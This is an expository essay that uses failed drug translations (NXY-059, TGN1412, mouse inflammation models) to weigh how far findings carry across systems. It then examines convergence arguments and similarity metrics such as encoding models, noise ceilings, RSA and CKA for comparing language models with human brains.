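In *The 5% Problem*, Sueur (2026) sorted 86 works that cite Ineichen and colleagues by their position on animal research. Ten defended it, but all of these limited their case to particular fields or asked for reforms. Twelve criticised it, and 22 developed or promoted methods that do not use live animals. The largest group, 39 works, took neither side, and many of these cited the 5% figure only as background. Sueur did the sorting alone and openly opposes animal experiments, so the counts are only a rough guide.

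He accepts that a treatment can miss approval for lack of money or because of manufacturing problems, so the 5% doesn't directly measure how well results in animals predict results in humans. But he still thinks the animals are the main problem. Leenaars and colleagues describe a long-running disagreement between those who think animals differ too much from people to predict human responses and those who think animals are generally useful and badly designed experiments explain most of the failures. The two explanations call for different remedies, and there are clear examples of each.

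### NXY-059: weak experiments

During a stroke, part of the brain loses its blood supply, and reactive molecules called free radicals help kill the starved tissue. The drug NXY-059 traps free radicals. *Neuroprotection for Stroke* reports that a meta-analysis of animal experiments suggested the drug reduced the volume of dead tissue by as much as 43%. The drug also protected marmosets, which are more closely related to people than rats are. It met all the STAIR criteria, which stroke researchers from universities and industry had drawn up to identify drugs worth trying in patients.

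In the first large trial, SAINT I, patients who received NXY-059 had less disability three months later. Anyone comparing animals with people at that point would have concluded that the animal results held in humans. The second trial, SAINT II, found no benefit. The two trials included 4,946 patients, according to *Systematic Review - Combining Neuroprotection With Reperfusion in Acute Ischemic Stroke*. Over a third also received clot-dissolving treatment, and in that group 43.0% had a good outcome with NXY-059, compared with 42.4% without it.

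Macleod and colleagues re-examined the animal evidence in 2008, in *Evidence for the efficacy of NXY-059 in experimental focal cerebral ischaemia is confounded by study quality*. The drug appeared to work less well in the experiments that had taken more precautions against bias. Without such precautions, an experimenter who chooses which rats get the drug may pick the healthier ones without meaning to, and if she knows which brains came from treated rats, she may resolve doubtful measurements in the drug's favour.

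Selective publication probably exaggerated the drug's effect further. *Translational Block in Stroke* cites estimates that as many as one in seven animal stroke experiments remain unpublished, and that hiding negative results inflates the published effects by about 30%. These estimates are for the whole field, not NXY-059 specifically. Correcting the 43% reduction for that inflation would still leave a reduction of about a third, so selective publication could explain the failure only in combination with weak experiments.

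A species difference may also have played some part. *Neuroprotection in Acute Ischemic Stroke* mentions later experiments in which Antonic and colleagues tested NXY-059 on human neurons grown from stem cells and found no protection. This result is consistent with the drug working only in rodents, but also with it never having worked in any species. The evidence on study quality makes it more likely that the drug never worked.

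### TGN1412: a species difference at the decisive step

In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received an antibody called TGN1412 in its first human trial. The antibody activates immune cells called T cells by binding to a receptor called CD28. Its developer, TeGenero, hoped it would mainly stimulate the T cells that restrain the immune system, and so treat diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. Macaques had tolerated doses about 500 times larger relative to body weight. Within hours, all six volunteers had a massive release of inflammatory signals, known as a cytokine storm, and their organs began to fail. All of them survived after intensive care.

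TeGenero had good reason to choose macaques, because the part of CD28 that the antibody binds to is the same in macaques and people. But the effects of binding depend on which cells carry CD28. Effector memory T cells react quickly to a threat by releasing inflammatory signals. Eastwood and colleagues found in 2010 that these cells carry CD28 in people but not in macaques (*Monoclonal antibody TGN1412 trial failure explained by species differences in CD28 expression on CD4+ effector memory T-cells*). The antibody therefore could not set off the same reaction in macaques.

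Better experiments on macaques would not have helped, because the animals would have tolerated the antibody just as well with perfect randomisation and blinding. The developer needed to compare macaques and humans at the stage where a difference would matter most, as in comparative process tracing.

Even a test on human cells could have been falsely reassuring if it left out the conditions that made TGN1412 dangerous. After the trial, researchers found that the antibody hardly stimulated human blood cells in a dish when it was dissolved, but provoked a strong reaction when it was fixed to a surface.

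### Mouse models of inflammation: two conclusions from the same data

NXY-059 and TGN1412 produced clear results in people, but researchers can disagree about whether an animal resembles people even when they have measurements from both.

Seok, Warren and colleagues (2013), in *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, compared gene activity in people and mice after burns, injuries and exposure to a bacterial toxin. About 5,000 genes changed activity significantly in people. The responses of the corresponding mouse genes accounted for at most about a tenth of the variation in the human responses (R² between 0.0 and 0.1), which is close to what chance would give.

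Takao and Miyakawa (2015) reanalysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion, that genomic responses in mouse models "greatly mimic" those in human inflammatory diseases. They used only genes whose activity had changed significantly in both species. Among these, correlations between mouse and human responses ranged from 0.43 to 0.68, and between 77% and 93% of the genes changed in the same direction.

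Part of the contrast comes from the units. An R² of 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, so the two sets of results are somewhat closer than they look. Most of the contrast comes from the choice of genes. Suppose 1,000 genes change in patients, 200 of these also change in mice, and 170 of the 200 change in the same direction. Seok's team would look at all 1,000 and find that mice reproduce 17% of the human changes. Takao and Miyakawa would look at only the 200 and find 85% agreement.

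Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Seok's team asked how much of the human response would appear in a mouse, while Takao and Miyakawa asked whether genes that respond in both species change in the same direction. Only about half of those genes would agree in direction by chance, so Takao and Miyakawa's result is evidence that the two species share something, but it supports a much narrower claim than the one in their title.

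Neither calculation quite fits a researcher who has only mouse data and wants to know how likely a gene that changes in mice is to change in the same way in patients. If another 300 genes in the invented example change only in mice, she starts from 500 genes and is right about 170 of them, or 34%. She can't first discard the genes that don't respond in people without running into the extrapolator's circle again, because she would need the human data that she is using mice to avoid collecting.

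*Defining the optimal animal model for translational research* attributes the contradiction to a lack of standard methods for such analyses, and proposes comparing predefined sets of genes to avoid arbitrary filtering. That should make it harder for researchers to choose a convenient answer, though they still have to decide which question matters. *Adding robustness to rigor and reproducibility for the three Rs* points out that both analyses compared a varied group of people with a single inbred strain of mouse, so neither could show how mice in general respond.

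*Inflammatory findings on species extrapolations*, a commentary on the work of Seok's team, argues that there is no reason to expect better agreement in any other field, but one disputed comparison of gene activity cannot support such a broad conclusion.

### Why most positive results can be wrong even when the test is fairly good

Suppose that researchers test many candidate findings in a source system, and that a certain share of them, $p$, would hold in the target. Let $s$ be the share of these true findings that give a positive result in the source, and $f$ the share of the false ones that also do. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a finding with a positive result holds in the target:

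$$P(\text{holds} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10% of candidate findings hold in humans, and animal studies give a positive result for 80% of the findings that hold and 30% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 findings, 100 hold in humans, and 80 of those test positive in animals. Of the 900 that don't hold, 270 also test positive. Only 80 of the 350 positive results hold in humans, so a positive result in animals raises the chance that a finding holds in humans from 10% to about 23%.

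Now suppose that better experiments reduce $f$ from 30% to 5%. The same 80 true findings test positive, but only 45 false ones do, so the chance rises to 64%. Raising $s$ helps much less. If the source detected every true finding but $f$ stayed at 30%, the chance would be only 27%.

The starting share also matters. If 30% of the candidate findings held in the target, the original test would raise the chance to 53%. The same experiment is therefore more convincing when researchers already have good reasons to expect similarity. *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* relies mainly on likelihood ratios ($s/f$ in the example) because, unlike the final percentage, they do not depend on how common true findings are.

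Tests for cancer-causing drugs show the same pattern in real data. Leenaars and colleagues summarise a study by Alden and colleagues, who used drug labels to compare rodent and human results for 287 drugs. Rodents developed cancer with 73% of the drugs that caused it in people, but only 20% of the 161 drugs that caused cancer in rodents also did so in people. These figures imply that about 15% of all the drugs caused cancer in people, and that more than half of those that didn't still tested positive in rodents. A negative result was more informative, as 90% of the drugs that were negative in rodents were also negative in people. Labels are an imperfect record of human cancer because a drug can cause cases that nobody traces back to it.

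### Which cause matters more?

Some of the false positives in the calculation, $f$, are findings that are false even in the source but looked true because of a flawed experiment. Others are true of the source but not of the target. Better experiments remove only the first kind, so how far researchers could reduce the 30% in the example depends on how much of it comes from real differences between the two systems.

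Ineichen and colleagues lean towards blaming weak study design, in both animal studies and early human trials, when results in animals fail to hold in humans. They cite a review of 37 stroke treatments in which the benefits shrank from animal studies to early trials in patients, and shrank again in large trials. A species difference could explain the first drop but not the second, because the early and large trials were both in people. Bias in small, early studies seems a more likely cause of the second drop.

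*Is it possible to overcome issues of external validity* (Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga, 2018) argues that researchers have paid too much attention to flaws within experiments and too little to external validity, which is how far a result applies beyond the conditions of the experiment. Differences between species can limit external validity, and so can differences in circumstances. Researchers have usually tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, while the patients are mostly old and have other illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals typically received drugs about 9.5 minutes after their hearts stopped, compared with about 19.4 minutes for people. A drug could fail in people because they received it later, even if both species responded to it identically.

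Sueur argues against blaming poor quality, but the work he cites fits the weak-experiment explanation quite well. In that work, stricter animal studies, including ones repeated across several laboratories, found smaller effects. He reasons that if quality were the main problem, stricter studies should have translated better. But if a drug does little for patients, an experiment that finds it does little for rats is more accurate than one that finds a large benefit. In the invented example, the better experiment gave 125 positive results instead of 350, and each one was nearly three times as likely to be true.

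The reasons drugs fail in trials don't settle the matter either. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, combined 36 datasets and found that biological reasons, such as lack of effect or poor safety, accounted for about 77% of reported failures. Several members of the team belong to organisations that oppose animal testing, yet when a critic challenged their interpretation, Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Six decades of evidence*, replied that they had not measured how many failures were due to species differences. A drug that has no effect in patients may have had none in animals either, or doctors may have given the wrong dose.

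To separate the two causes, researchers would have to repeat a large sample of positive animal experiments under strict conditions, then test the drugs that still worked in well-run human trials. Failures in those trials would be good evidence of real differences between animals and people. Until someone does this, both causes are probably common, but their relative shares are unknown.

All of these records include few drugs that failed in animals, because companies rarely give such drugs to people. Nobody knows how many of them would have worked. Researchers can estimate how often a positive animal result is wrong, but they have much less information about negative results.

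### Which lessons apply to brains and neural networks?

The 5% and the 3 in 83 are not evidence that findings about networks rarely hold in brains, and it would be wrong to use them as a starting estimate. A drug has to survive the body's metabolism, be safe at a useful dose, attract investors and satisfy a regulator, often over a decade or more. A claim that a brain and a network share a mechanism does not have to meet any of these requirements.

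A result from any stand-in, whether an animal or a network, may be false even of the stand-in itself. This problem should be easier to deal with in networks than in animals, because a researcher can retrain a network from a new random start or repeat the test on other designs at modest cost. If she studies only one trained network, her finding may be peculiar to that network, much as a finding from one inbred strain of mouse may be peculiar to that strain.

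Selective reporting is a risk wherever researchers can try many comparisons. A team might compare every layer of twenty networks with a set of brain recordings and publish only the best match. In the inflammation dispute, the conclusion depended on the choice of measure, and brain scores also depend heavily on method. It is safest to choose the measure before seeing the results and to select the findings using only what is known about the source.

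TGN1412 also has a fairly direct parallel in comparisons between networks and brains. Macaques and people matched perfectly at the receptor, but they differed in an important way at a later step. Similarly, a network and a brain might represent the same information about a sentence but use it differently at later stages. Evidence of similarity at one stage should count for little if the conclusion depends on another.

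The hardest number to estimate for brains and networks is $p$, the probability, before anyone tests it, that a finding will carry over. Researchers can expect some similarity between mice and people because common ancestry gave them many of the same genes and cell types, but they need a different reason to expect similarity between brains and networks.

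## Why expect shared mechanisms without a common ancestor?

In biology, homology is similarity that two species inherited from a common ancestor. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, describe the visual systems of humans and other primates as highly homologous, so a researcher who records from a monkey's primary visual cortex knows which part of the human brain to compare it with.

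A language model and a brain have no common ancestor, so the usual reason to expect similar mechanisms in them is convergence, in which two systems independently arrive at similar solutions because they face similar demands. Fins, for example, evolved separately in several lineages of swimming animals.

Species may inherit useless details as well as useful ones from a common ancestor (homology), whereas convergence gives a reason to expect similarity only in features that the task requires. For example, octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, and both kinds of eye have a lens that focuses light onto a retina. But vertebrates have a blind spot where the optic nerve passes through the retina, and octopuses don't, because their nerve fibres leave from behind it. It is therefore reasonable to study the human blind spot in mice, but not in octopuses.

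Still, shared ancestry is only an initial reason to expect shared mechanisms. Kaplan points out in *Repurposing model organisms in neuroscience* that neuroscientists rarely choose their animals mainly for how well they represent other species. Medical researchers often look for a more specific similarity to humans than kinship. According to Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, they prefer mice for studying tumours because mice share cancer-gene pathways with humans. For influenza they prefer ferrets, whose lung physiology is similar to ours, even though mice are more closely related to humans.

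### The argument from convergence

In the second part of their work, Cao and Yamins explain why a network might come to resemble a brain. Their argument can be put in steps:

1. The brain and the network both perform the same task well.
2. The task is hard, so few of the possible arrangements of their parts can perform it.
3. Evolution and learning shaped the brain for the task, and training shaped the network for it, so each has reached one of those few arrangements.
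4. The arrangements that work resemble one another in the respects that matter for the task.
5. The brain and the network therefore probably resemble each other in those respects.

Cao and Yamins call the idea behind this the contravariance principle: the harder the task, the smaller the set of systems that can perform it. They count task A as harder than task B if everything that solves A also solves B. Writing $S_A$ and $S_B$ for the two sets of solutions,

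$$S_A \subseteq S_B$$

Many different networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer could sort photographs of real scenes into a thousand categories. Researchers who want a network that resembles the brain should therefore train it on the realistic task, even though a simplified task would be easier to analyse.

Cao and Yamins say that the principle is a tautology. That is true of how many solutions remain as a task gets harder, but the argument also needs those solutions to be alike. If a hundred designs can perform a task and it then becomes so hard that only two still can, those two might be nearly identical or the two most different designs of the hundred. Cao and Yamins recognise this possibility, and expect a network to look like the brain if only one solution exists or if all solutions are similar, but not if several very different ones would work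 and evolution happened to find one of them. Which of these is true of a given task is an empirical question.

Cao and Yamins draw their main evidence from vision. Networks trained only to label photographs, without any brain data, predicted the responses of neurons in several areas of the monkey visual cortex. Untrained networks, shallower networks and layers paired with the wrong brain areas all did worse. Cao and Yamins argue that this success would be an extraordinary coincidence if the networks had nothing important in common with the brain. They add that the best networks came from engineers who wanted to win image-recognition contests and knew little neuroscience. However, they acknowledge that the engineers' designs built on decades-old work inspired by neuroscience. Some of the resemblance may therefore come from neuroscience, which would make it weaker evidence of convergence.

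### A mathematical version

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved in *Contravariance Theory* that under certain conditions the solutions to a hard task must be alike. They distinguish two degrees of similarity between layers of two networks. In weak equivalence, a linear formula converts one layer's activity into the other's, so a unit in one network may correspond to a combination of many units in the other. In strong equivalence, the units correspond one to one, apart from differences of scale.

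The proof uses the simple nonlinear step that each unit performs, such as replacing every negative number with zero. This step puts a kink in the unit's response, and the linear formulas in question can't remove a kink. If two networks are weakly equivalent both before and after the step, their kinks have to line up, which forces individual units to correspond. This holds only for units that the task really uses. The share of a layer's units that must correspond is at least

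$$\frac{m}{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of units in the layer and $m$ is the smallest number that any network of the same general design would have to use there to solve the task to a given accuracy. Suppose a task requires 800 units. In a layer of 1,000 units, at least 80% must correspond to units in the other network. In a layer of 10,000, the guarantee falls to 8%.

Yamins and Nayebi also proved that if two minimal networks solve a sufficiently hard task and are weakly equivalent at the final layer, they are weakly equivalent at the earlier layers too. They conclude that convergence between brains and networks is "probably inevitable".

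That conclusion goes beyond the theorems, which cover pairs of artificial networks with similar layered designs and few or no spare units. Nobody has shown that the brain meets these conditions, and a large language model probably has many spare units. Researchers could still check whether convergence is strongest in networks that are only just big enough for their task, as the theorems suggest it should be.

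### Better networks that resemble the brain less

If hard tasks push networks towards the brain's solution, networks that perform better should resemble the brain more. For years they did, and Yamins and Nayebi point to results from vision, hearing and language in which the networks that did best at their tasks also tended to predict brain activity best.

The trend has since weakened in vision. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared networks with primates on three benchmarks. As the networks approached or passed human accuracy, their match to primate perception and neural responses levelled off and in some cases worsened. Linsley and colleagues suggest that the newer networks may use visual strategies that primates do not.

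A defender of contravariance can fairly reply that if people can't reach a certain accuracy, the human visual system isn't among the solutions to the task at that level, so there is no reason to expect the other solutions to resemble it. Newer networks also tend to be larger, which leaves room for more kinds of solution. But this reply weakens the original claim, because convergence then supports a transfer only when the brain and the network perform the task at a similar level and with similar resources. The most capable network may therefore not be the best one to compare with a brain.

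### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a broader convergence. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that capable networks increasingly represent the world in the same way, even when they learn from different kinds of data. As part of their evidence, they compared networks trained on images with networks trained on text. The larger the networks were, the more closely the two kinds matched in which items they represented as similar. They suggest this happens because images and text both reflect the same world, and a network has to capture the structure of that world to predict either of them well.

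Futrell and Mahowald cite this work to support the idea that different designs can arrive at similar representations, which then serve as hypotheses about the brain. They remain hypotheses because networks could become more like one another while becoming less like brains. The vision results of Linsley and colleagues are roughly what we would expect to see if that were happening. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) also argues against easy convergence, because patterns of match across brain regions expose the limits of such models.

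Even if the hypothesis holds for brains too, it supports only a claim about representations. A brain and a network could both represent a wolf as more like a dog than like a spoon, yet arrive at that representation by unrelated steps. Their representations may also match only in part. In the scanner study by Fodor and colleagues, transformers failed to match the brain when the words were held nearly constant and only the sentence structure varied.

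### The link through human text

Language models do have one direct connection to human brains, since people wrote most of the text they learn from. This text reflects much of what people know and how they group things. For example, it often mentions doctors near hospitals, and it mentions dogs biting children more often than children biting dogs. A model that predicts text well will pick up these patterns, so we should expect some agreement between models and people about content, whether or not they process it similarly.

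A program trained on records of human chess games to predict the next move will learn which openings people like and which blunders they tend to make. It may also have to work out some of the things a player works out, such as whether a piece is under attack. But the records do not show whether a player found a move by calculating ahead or by recognising a familiar position, and the program could make the same prediction in a third way. Similarly, a writer may struggle with a sentence for ten minutes and leave no sign of it in the finished text.

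How likely a finding is to carry over, before anyone tests it, therefore depends on the kind of finding. Findings about which concepts people treat as similar should be fairly likely to carry over. Findings about how long a step takes, how much a person can hold in memory, or how a brain injury affects speech should be much less likely to, because text contains little information about any of these.

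The link through text also makes convergence harder to demonstrate. If a language model and a brain organise word meanings similarly, they may have solved the same problem in the same way, or the model may have copied the result from human writing. The match may also come from the experimental materials, as with the word lengths in Toneva's study. Researchers could try to separate the first two explanations by looking for similarities in processing that the model could not have learned from its training text.

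### Are language models "model systems" for human language?

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, argue that language models can serve as "model systems" for studying language. They reject the view that linguists can learn no more from a language model than fish biologists can from a submarine. They also reject the subtler objection that neural networks' success with language is uninformative because such networks can learn to imitate any pattern.

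Futrell and Mahowald argue that the models have learned real grammatical structure. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should predict "are", even though the nearest noun is singular, and GPT-2 favoured the grammatical verb in nearly all the sentences of this kind that they show. In a 2024 study they wrote with Kallini and others, models had more trouble learning artificial, supposedly impossible versions of English than learning English itself. This suggests that some constraints on what networks learn easily also apply to human languages, which helps the case for convergence a little. It would help more if people could not learn impossible languages, but Futrell and Mahowald mention an experiment in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as well as the real language.

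Resnik requires more of a model, namely that its parts and the relations between them correspond to those of the real system. He doesn't object to using language models as tools. For example, researchers who study how people anticipate words can use a language model to generate plausible continuations of a sentence without assuming that the brain generates them in the same way. But he doubts that convergence is a good reason to expect corresponding mechanisms.

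One of Resnik's objections to the argument for convergence is that language, unlike object recognition, breaks down into very distinct subproblems. Suppose there are four, with three equally good solutions each. Two systems that chose independently would agree on any one subproblem a third of the time, but on all four only once in 81 times. So the difficulty of language as a whole would not show that any particular part of it has only one good solution. Futrell and Mahowald reply that psycholinguists have exaggerated the divisions, and that people process sound, grammar, meaning and context in a much more unified way. If the subproblems constrain one another, fewer combinations will work and convergence becomes more likely. However, the experiments they cite were on people, and a network might still process these separately. Resnik's objection limits the argument but doesn't defeat it, because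 researchers can still argue for convergence one subproblem at a time.

Resnik's sharks and dolphins, which catch similar prey using different senses, are a counterexample to the claim that a shared task produces a shared mechanism. But they are also a standard example of convergence, because both have fins and streamlined bodies. Few body shapes work well for fast swimming, but there is more than one way to find a fish. Systems can therefore converge on one feature and not on another, which is compatible with Cao and Yamins's claim. The example is a bigger problem for applying their principle to language models, because they expect similar solutions from systems with similar resources, and a shark and a dolphin, both built of nerve and muscle, have far more in common than a brain and a transformer.

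He also mentions the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. A program can compute it with a loop or by calling itself on smaller cases. This is a weaker counterexample because the task is easy, and contravariance predicts that easy tasks have many solutions.

Resnik then imagines two aliens who evolved in another galaxy. They read nearly everything ever written, become excellent conversationalists within a year, and let scientists examine their "brain-boxes". He asks why anyone would expect to find human mechanisms inside. Fluency alone is no reason to, and Resnik is right to reject the "argument from amazingness", his name for the inference from human-like performance to human-like workings. But someone who believes that the problem of language has few solutions will expect the aliens to have found one of them, and nothing in the story shows that this is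 wrong. Futrell and Mahowald don't share Resnik's intuition about the aliens, though they accept that convergence may be possible in theory and still not happen.

His comparison with medicine is a more damaging objection than his example of the aliens. Researchers who choose mice to study cancer or ferrets to study influenza already have solid evidence of a shared mechanism. The argument from convergence can justify looking for such evidence in a language model, but it can't replace it.

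### Model organisms or Krogh organisms?

If convergence doesn't settle what a network shares with a brain, researchers need another way to decide how to use the network. Toneva proposes treating AI models as model organisms. Scientists build a traditional computational model around a hypothesis, so they know what its parts are supposed to do. A language model's workings emerge during training, so neuroscientists must first find out what it computes, as they would with a mouse or a fruit fly. They can then disrupt a particular mechanism and see whether the match with the brain disappears. Toneva would also train the models further on brain recordings to make them more useful.

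The Transmitter's *Reserve the term ‘model organism’ for biological systems* (2026) objects to the name, arguing that it disregards the explanatory power of shared evolutionary history and may distort funding priorities. This objection counts against using the name as a reason to expect the results of Toneva's experiments to apply to brains, but not against the experiments themselves, which would be worth doing under any name.

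Hardalupas's comparison with Krogh organisms, which scientists choose for convenience, avoids that suggestion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the tortoise, whose windpipe branches unusually high in the neck, which let the physiologist August Krogh and his colleague Christian Bohr study each lung separately. Krogh organisms usually have no standard strains or lasting research infrastructure, and usually don't support generalisations the way model organisms can.

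Language models fit neither category perfectly. Any laboratory can download an exact copy of an open model, so open models are better standardised than inbred mice. Standardisation makes it easier for laboratories to reproduce one another's results, but it doesn't affect whether those results hold in a brain.

Toneva's proposal is mainly about how to study a network, and Hardalupas's comparison is mainly about what a researcher may conclude from it, so a researcher can accept both. For deciding on a transfer, the Krogh comparison is safer because it doesn't require assuming that the network is representative. Even so, it slightly overstates the case for transfer. Physiologists learned how nerve cells in general carry electrical signals by studying the squid's giant nerve fibre, and they could generalize from it because squid and human nerve cells have a common origin, which a network lacks.

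## How is similarity between a network and a brain measured?

In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* (2026), the neuroscientist Alex Williams mentions a review that found well over thirty methods of comparing neural activity. Encoding models, representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) are especially common. In all three, researchers present the same stimuli, such as a set of sentences, to people and to the network.

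### Encoding models

An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain recordings from a network's activity. For example, a researcher might scan people with fMRI while they read 100 sentences, then test how well one layer of a language model predicts the response of one voxel, the smallest block of tissue the scanner measures separately.

She runs the same sentences through the model and records the layer's activity. The model produces a list of numbers for every token, but she has only one brain response per sentence, so she must reduce these to one list per sentence. She can keep the last token's list or average all the tokens' lists. She then sets 20 sentences aside and uses the other 80 to find weights, one for each unit, that turn the layer's activity into an estimate of the voxel's response.

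A layer often has more units than the experiment has sentences, which is a problem when fitting weights to brain responses. GPT2-xl, the largest version of GPT-2, has 1,600 units per layer. With 1,600 adjustable weights, a researcher could exactly reproduce the responses to 80 sentences, even if those responses were random numbers. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved that a family of similarity measures has much the same problem, because these measures can't tell networks apart once there are at least as many units as stimuli.

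Most researchers therefore use ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - x_i^{\top}w\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}w_j^2\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is the voxel's response to sentence $i$, $x_i$ is the list of activities of the layer's $p$ units, $w$ is the list of weights, and $n$ is the number of training sentences. Both $y$ and $x$ are differences from their averages. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With one unit, the best weight would be $\sum xy / (\sum x^2 + \lambda)$. If $\sum xy$ is 8 and $\sum x^2$ is 10, the weight is 0.8 without a penalty and 0.4 when $\lambda$ is 10. Smaller weights fit the training sentences less closely, but they pick up less of the noise in them.

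The researcher chooses $\lambda$ by trying values on the training sentences alone. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of regression as the standard in the field.

Finally, she applies the weights to the 20 sentences she set aside and correlates the predictions with the voxel's actual responses. She repeats the procedure until every sentence has been in the test set once, then does the same for other voxels, layers and people. Researchers often report only the best layer's score, which is slightly too high if they use the test results to pick the layer.

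The regression can use any unit to predict any voxel. Doerig and colleagues point out that simple features from a network's early layers could therefore predict a high-level brain region, and that a single unit could account for thousands of brain cells with broadly similar preferences. A flexible regression can also hide large differences between networks by compensating for them.

### The noise ceiling

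Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because a person who reads the same sentence twice produces two different recordings. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best correlation that any model could achieve. If the researcher averages the recordings from $n$ presentations of each sentence, and the underlying response is the same every time, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the ceiling as

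$$\text{ceiling} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\eta^2/n}}$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the part of the response that repeats and $\sigma_\eta^2$ is the variance of the noise. If the noise variance is 5.25 times the signal variance, the ceiling is 0.40 for a single presentation and 0.81 for an average of ten. The brain and the network are the same in both cases.

Researchers usually divide the raw correlation by the ceiling, and many call the result the brain score:

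$$\text{brain score} = \frac{0.30}{0.40} = 0.75$$

The share of variance that a prediction explains is the square of its correlation. The network explains 9% of the variance in the recordings, and a perfect model would explain 16%. The network therefore explains about 56% of the explainable variance, not 75%, which is the ratio of the two correlations.

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) reported that the best language models predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variance in two sets of recordings. The ceilings were 0.32 and 0.17. When squared, these mean that even a perfect score would correspond to only about 10% of the variance in one set and 3% in the other. The paper cites a ceiling of 0.82 for recordings from monkey visual cortex, which corresponds to 67%.

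Some of the unexplained 90% or more is noise from the instruments. The rest is real brain activity that the sentences didn't cause, or didn't cause in the same way each time, such as a reader's wandering thoughts. A network can score 100% without having anything in common with any of that. What lies below the ceiling may also include more than language processing. Maier and colleagues note that if people's heart rate or gaze changes reliably at certain moments, the effect on the recordings counts as signal that a model could predict.

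Nobody can observe the noise-free response, so researchers must estimate the ceiling too. Schrimpf and colleagues predicted each person's recordings from those of the other participants, then extrapolated to an infinite number of participants. Maier and colleagues show that the curve used for this extrapolation tends to underestimate the ceiling, which inflates the brain score. This may explain why published scores often exceed the ceiling, which should be impossible.

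When researchers know only a lower bound for the ceiling, Maier and colleagues advise them to report a range from the raw correlation to the normalised score, capped at 1. In the example above, 0.75 would become "between 0.30 and 0.75". For the recordings with a ceiling of 0.32, "nearly 100%" would become roughly "between 0.32 and 1", which is much less impressive but probably fairer.

A simpler mistake is to forget a square root. Some methods estimate the share of variance that repeats, and the ceiling for a correlation is the square root of that share. If the share is 0.64, the ceiling is 0.80. A raw correlation of 0.30 should be divided by 0.80, which gives a score of 0.38. Someone who forgets the square root divides by 0.64 and gets 0.47, which is too high but looks plausible.

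### Representational similarity analysis

RSA needs no fitted weights. It compares the distances between stimuli within one system with the distances between the same stimuli in the other. Take these three sentences:

- A: "The dog bit the child."
- B: "The child was bitten by the dog."
- C: "The child bit the dog."

For each pair, the researcher measures how different the two patterns of brain activity are, commonly as 1 minus their correlation. She does the same with the model's activity. Suppose she gets these distances:

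| Pair | Distance in the brain | Rank | Distance in the model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| A and C | 0.9 | 3 | 0.7 | 2 |
| B and C | 0.8 | 2 | 0.9 | 3 |

Both systems treat the active sentence and its passive version as the most alike, but they disagree about which pair is the most different. The rank correlation uses the differences in rank, $d$, which are 0, 1 and −1, and the number of pairs, $m$, which is 3:

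$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{3 \times 8} = 0.5$$

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the same distances is 0.93. It uses the sizes of the distances, so the large gap between the closest pair and the other two matters more than the swap between 0.7 and 0.9. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of these measures, RSA originally used Pearson correlation to compare stimuli within a system and rank correlation to compare the two systems. Researchers have since used other combinations.

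Three pairs are far too few for a real study, because without ties the rank correlation could only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. But the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of sentences, and 100 sentences give 4,950 pairs.

Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, used RSA to compare 23 language models with fMRI recordings from five people. The Pearson correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.29 and the rank correlations from 0.14 to 0.21. They also calculated cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and got 0.98 or 0.99 for every model. Distances are never negative, so any two lists of distances point in broadly the same direction and have a high cosine similarity, even when the model and the brain are not closely alike.

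### Centered kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues introduced CKA as a way of comparing neural networks with one another. It also compares relations between stimuli, but uses similarities where RSA typically uses distances. The researcher first subtracts each unit's average activity across the sentences. She then multiplies the activity lists of two sentences together, unit by unit, and adds up the products. The result, $K_{ij}$, is large when sentences $i$ and $j$ push the same units in the same direction. With $L_{ij}$ as the corresponding number for the brain, the linear version of CKA is

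$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) ranges from 0 to 1. Reordering the units or multiplying all the activity by the same number leaves the score unchanged, but stretching some directions of activity more than others changes it, because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activity varies most.

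Kornblith and colleagues tested centered kernel alignment (CKA) on networks with the same design but different random starting weights. CKA reliably matched their corresponding layers, which earlier measures could not do. This was a good test because the correct matches were known in advance, whereas nobody knows the correct matches between a network and a brain.

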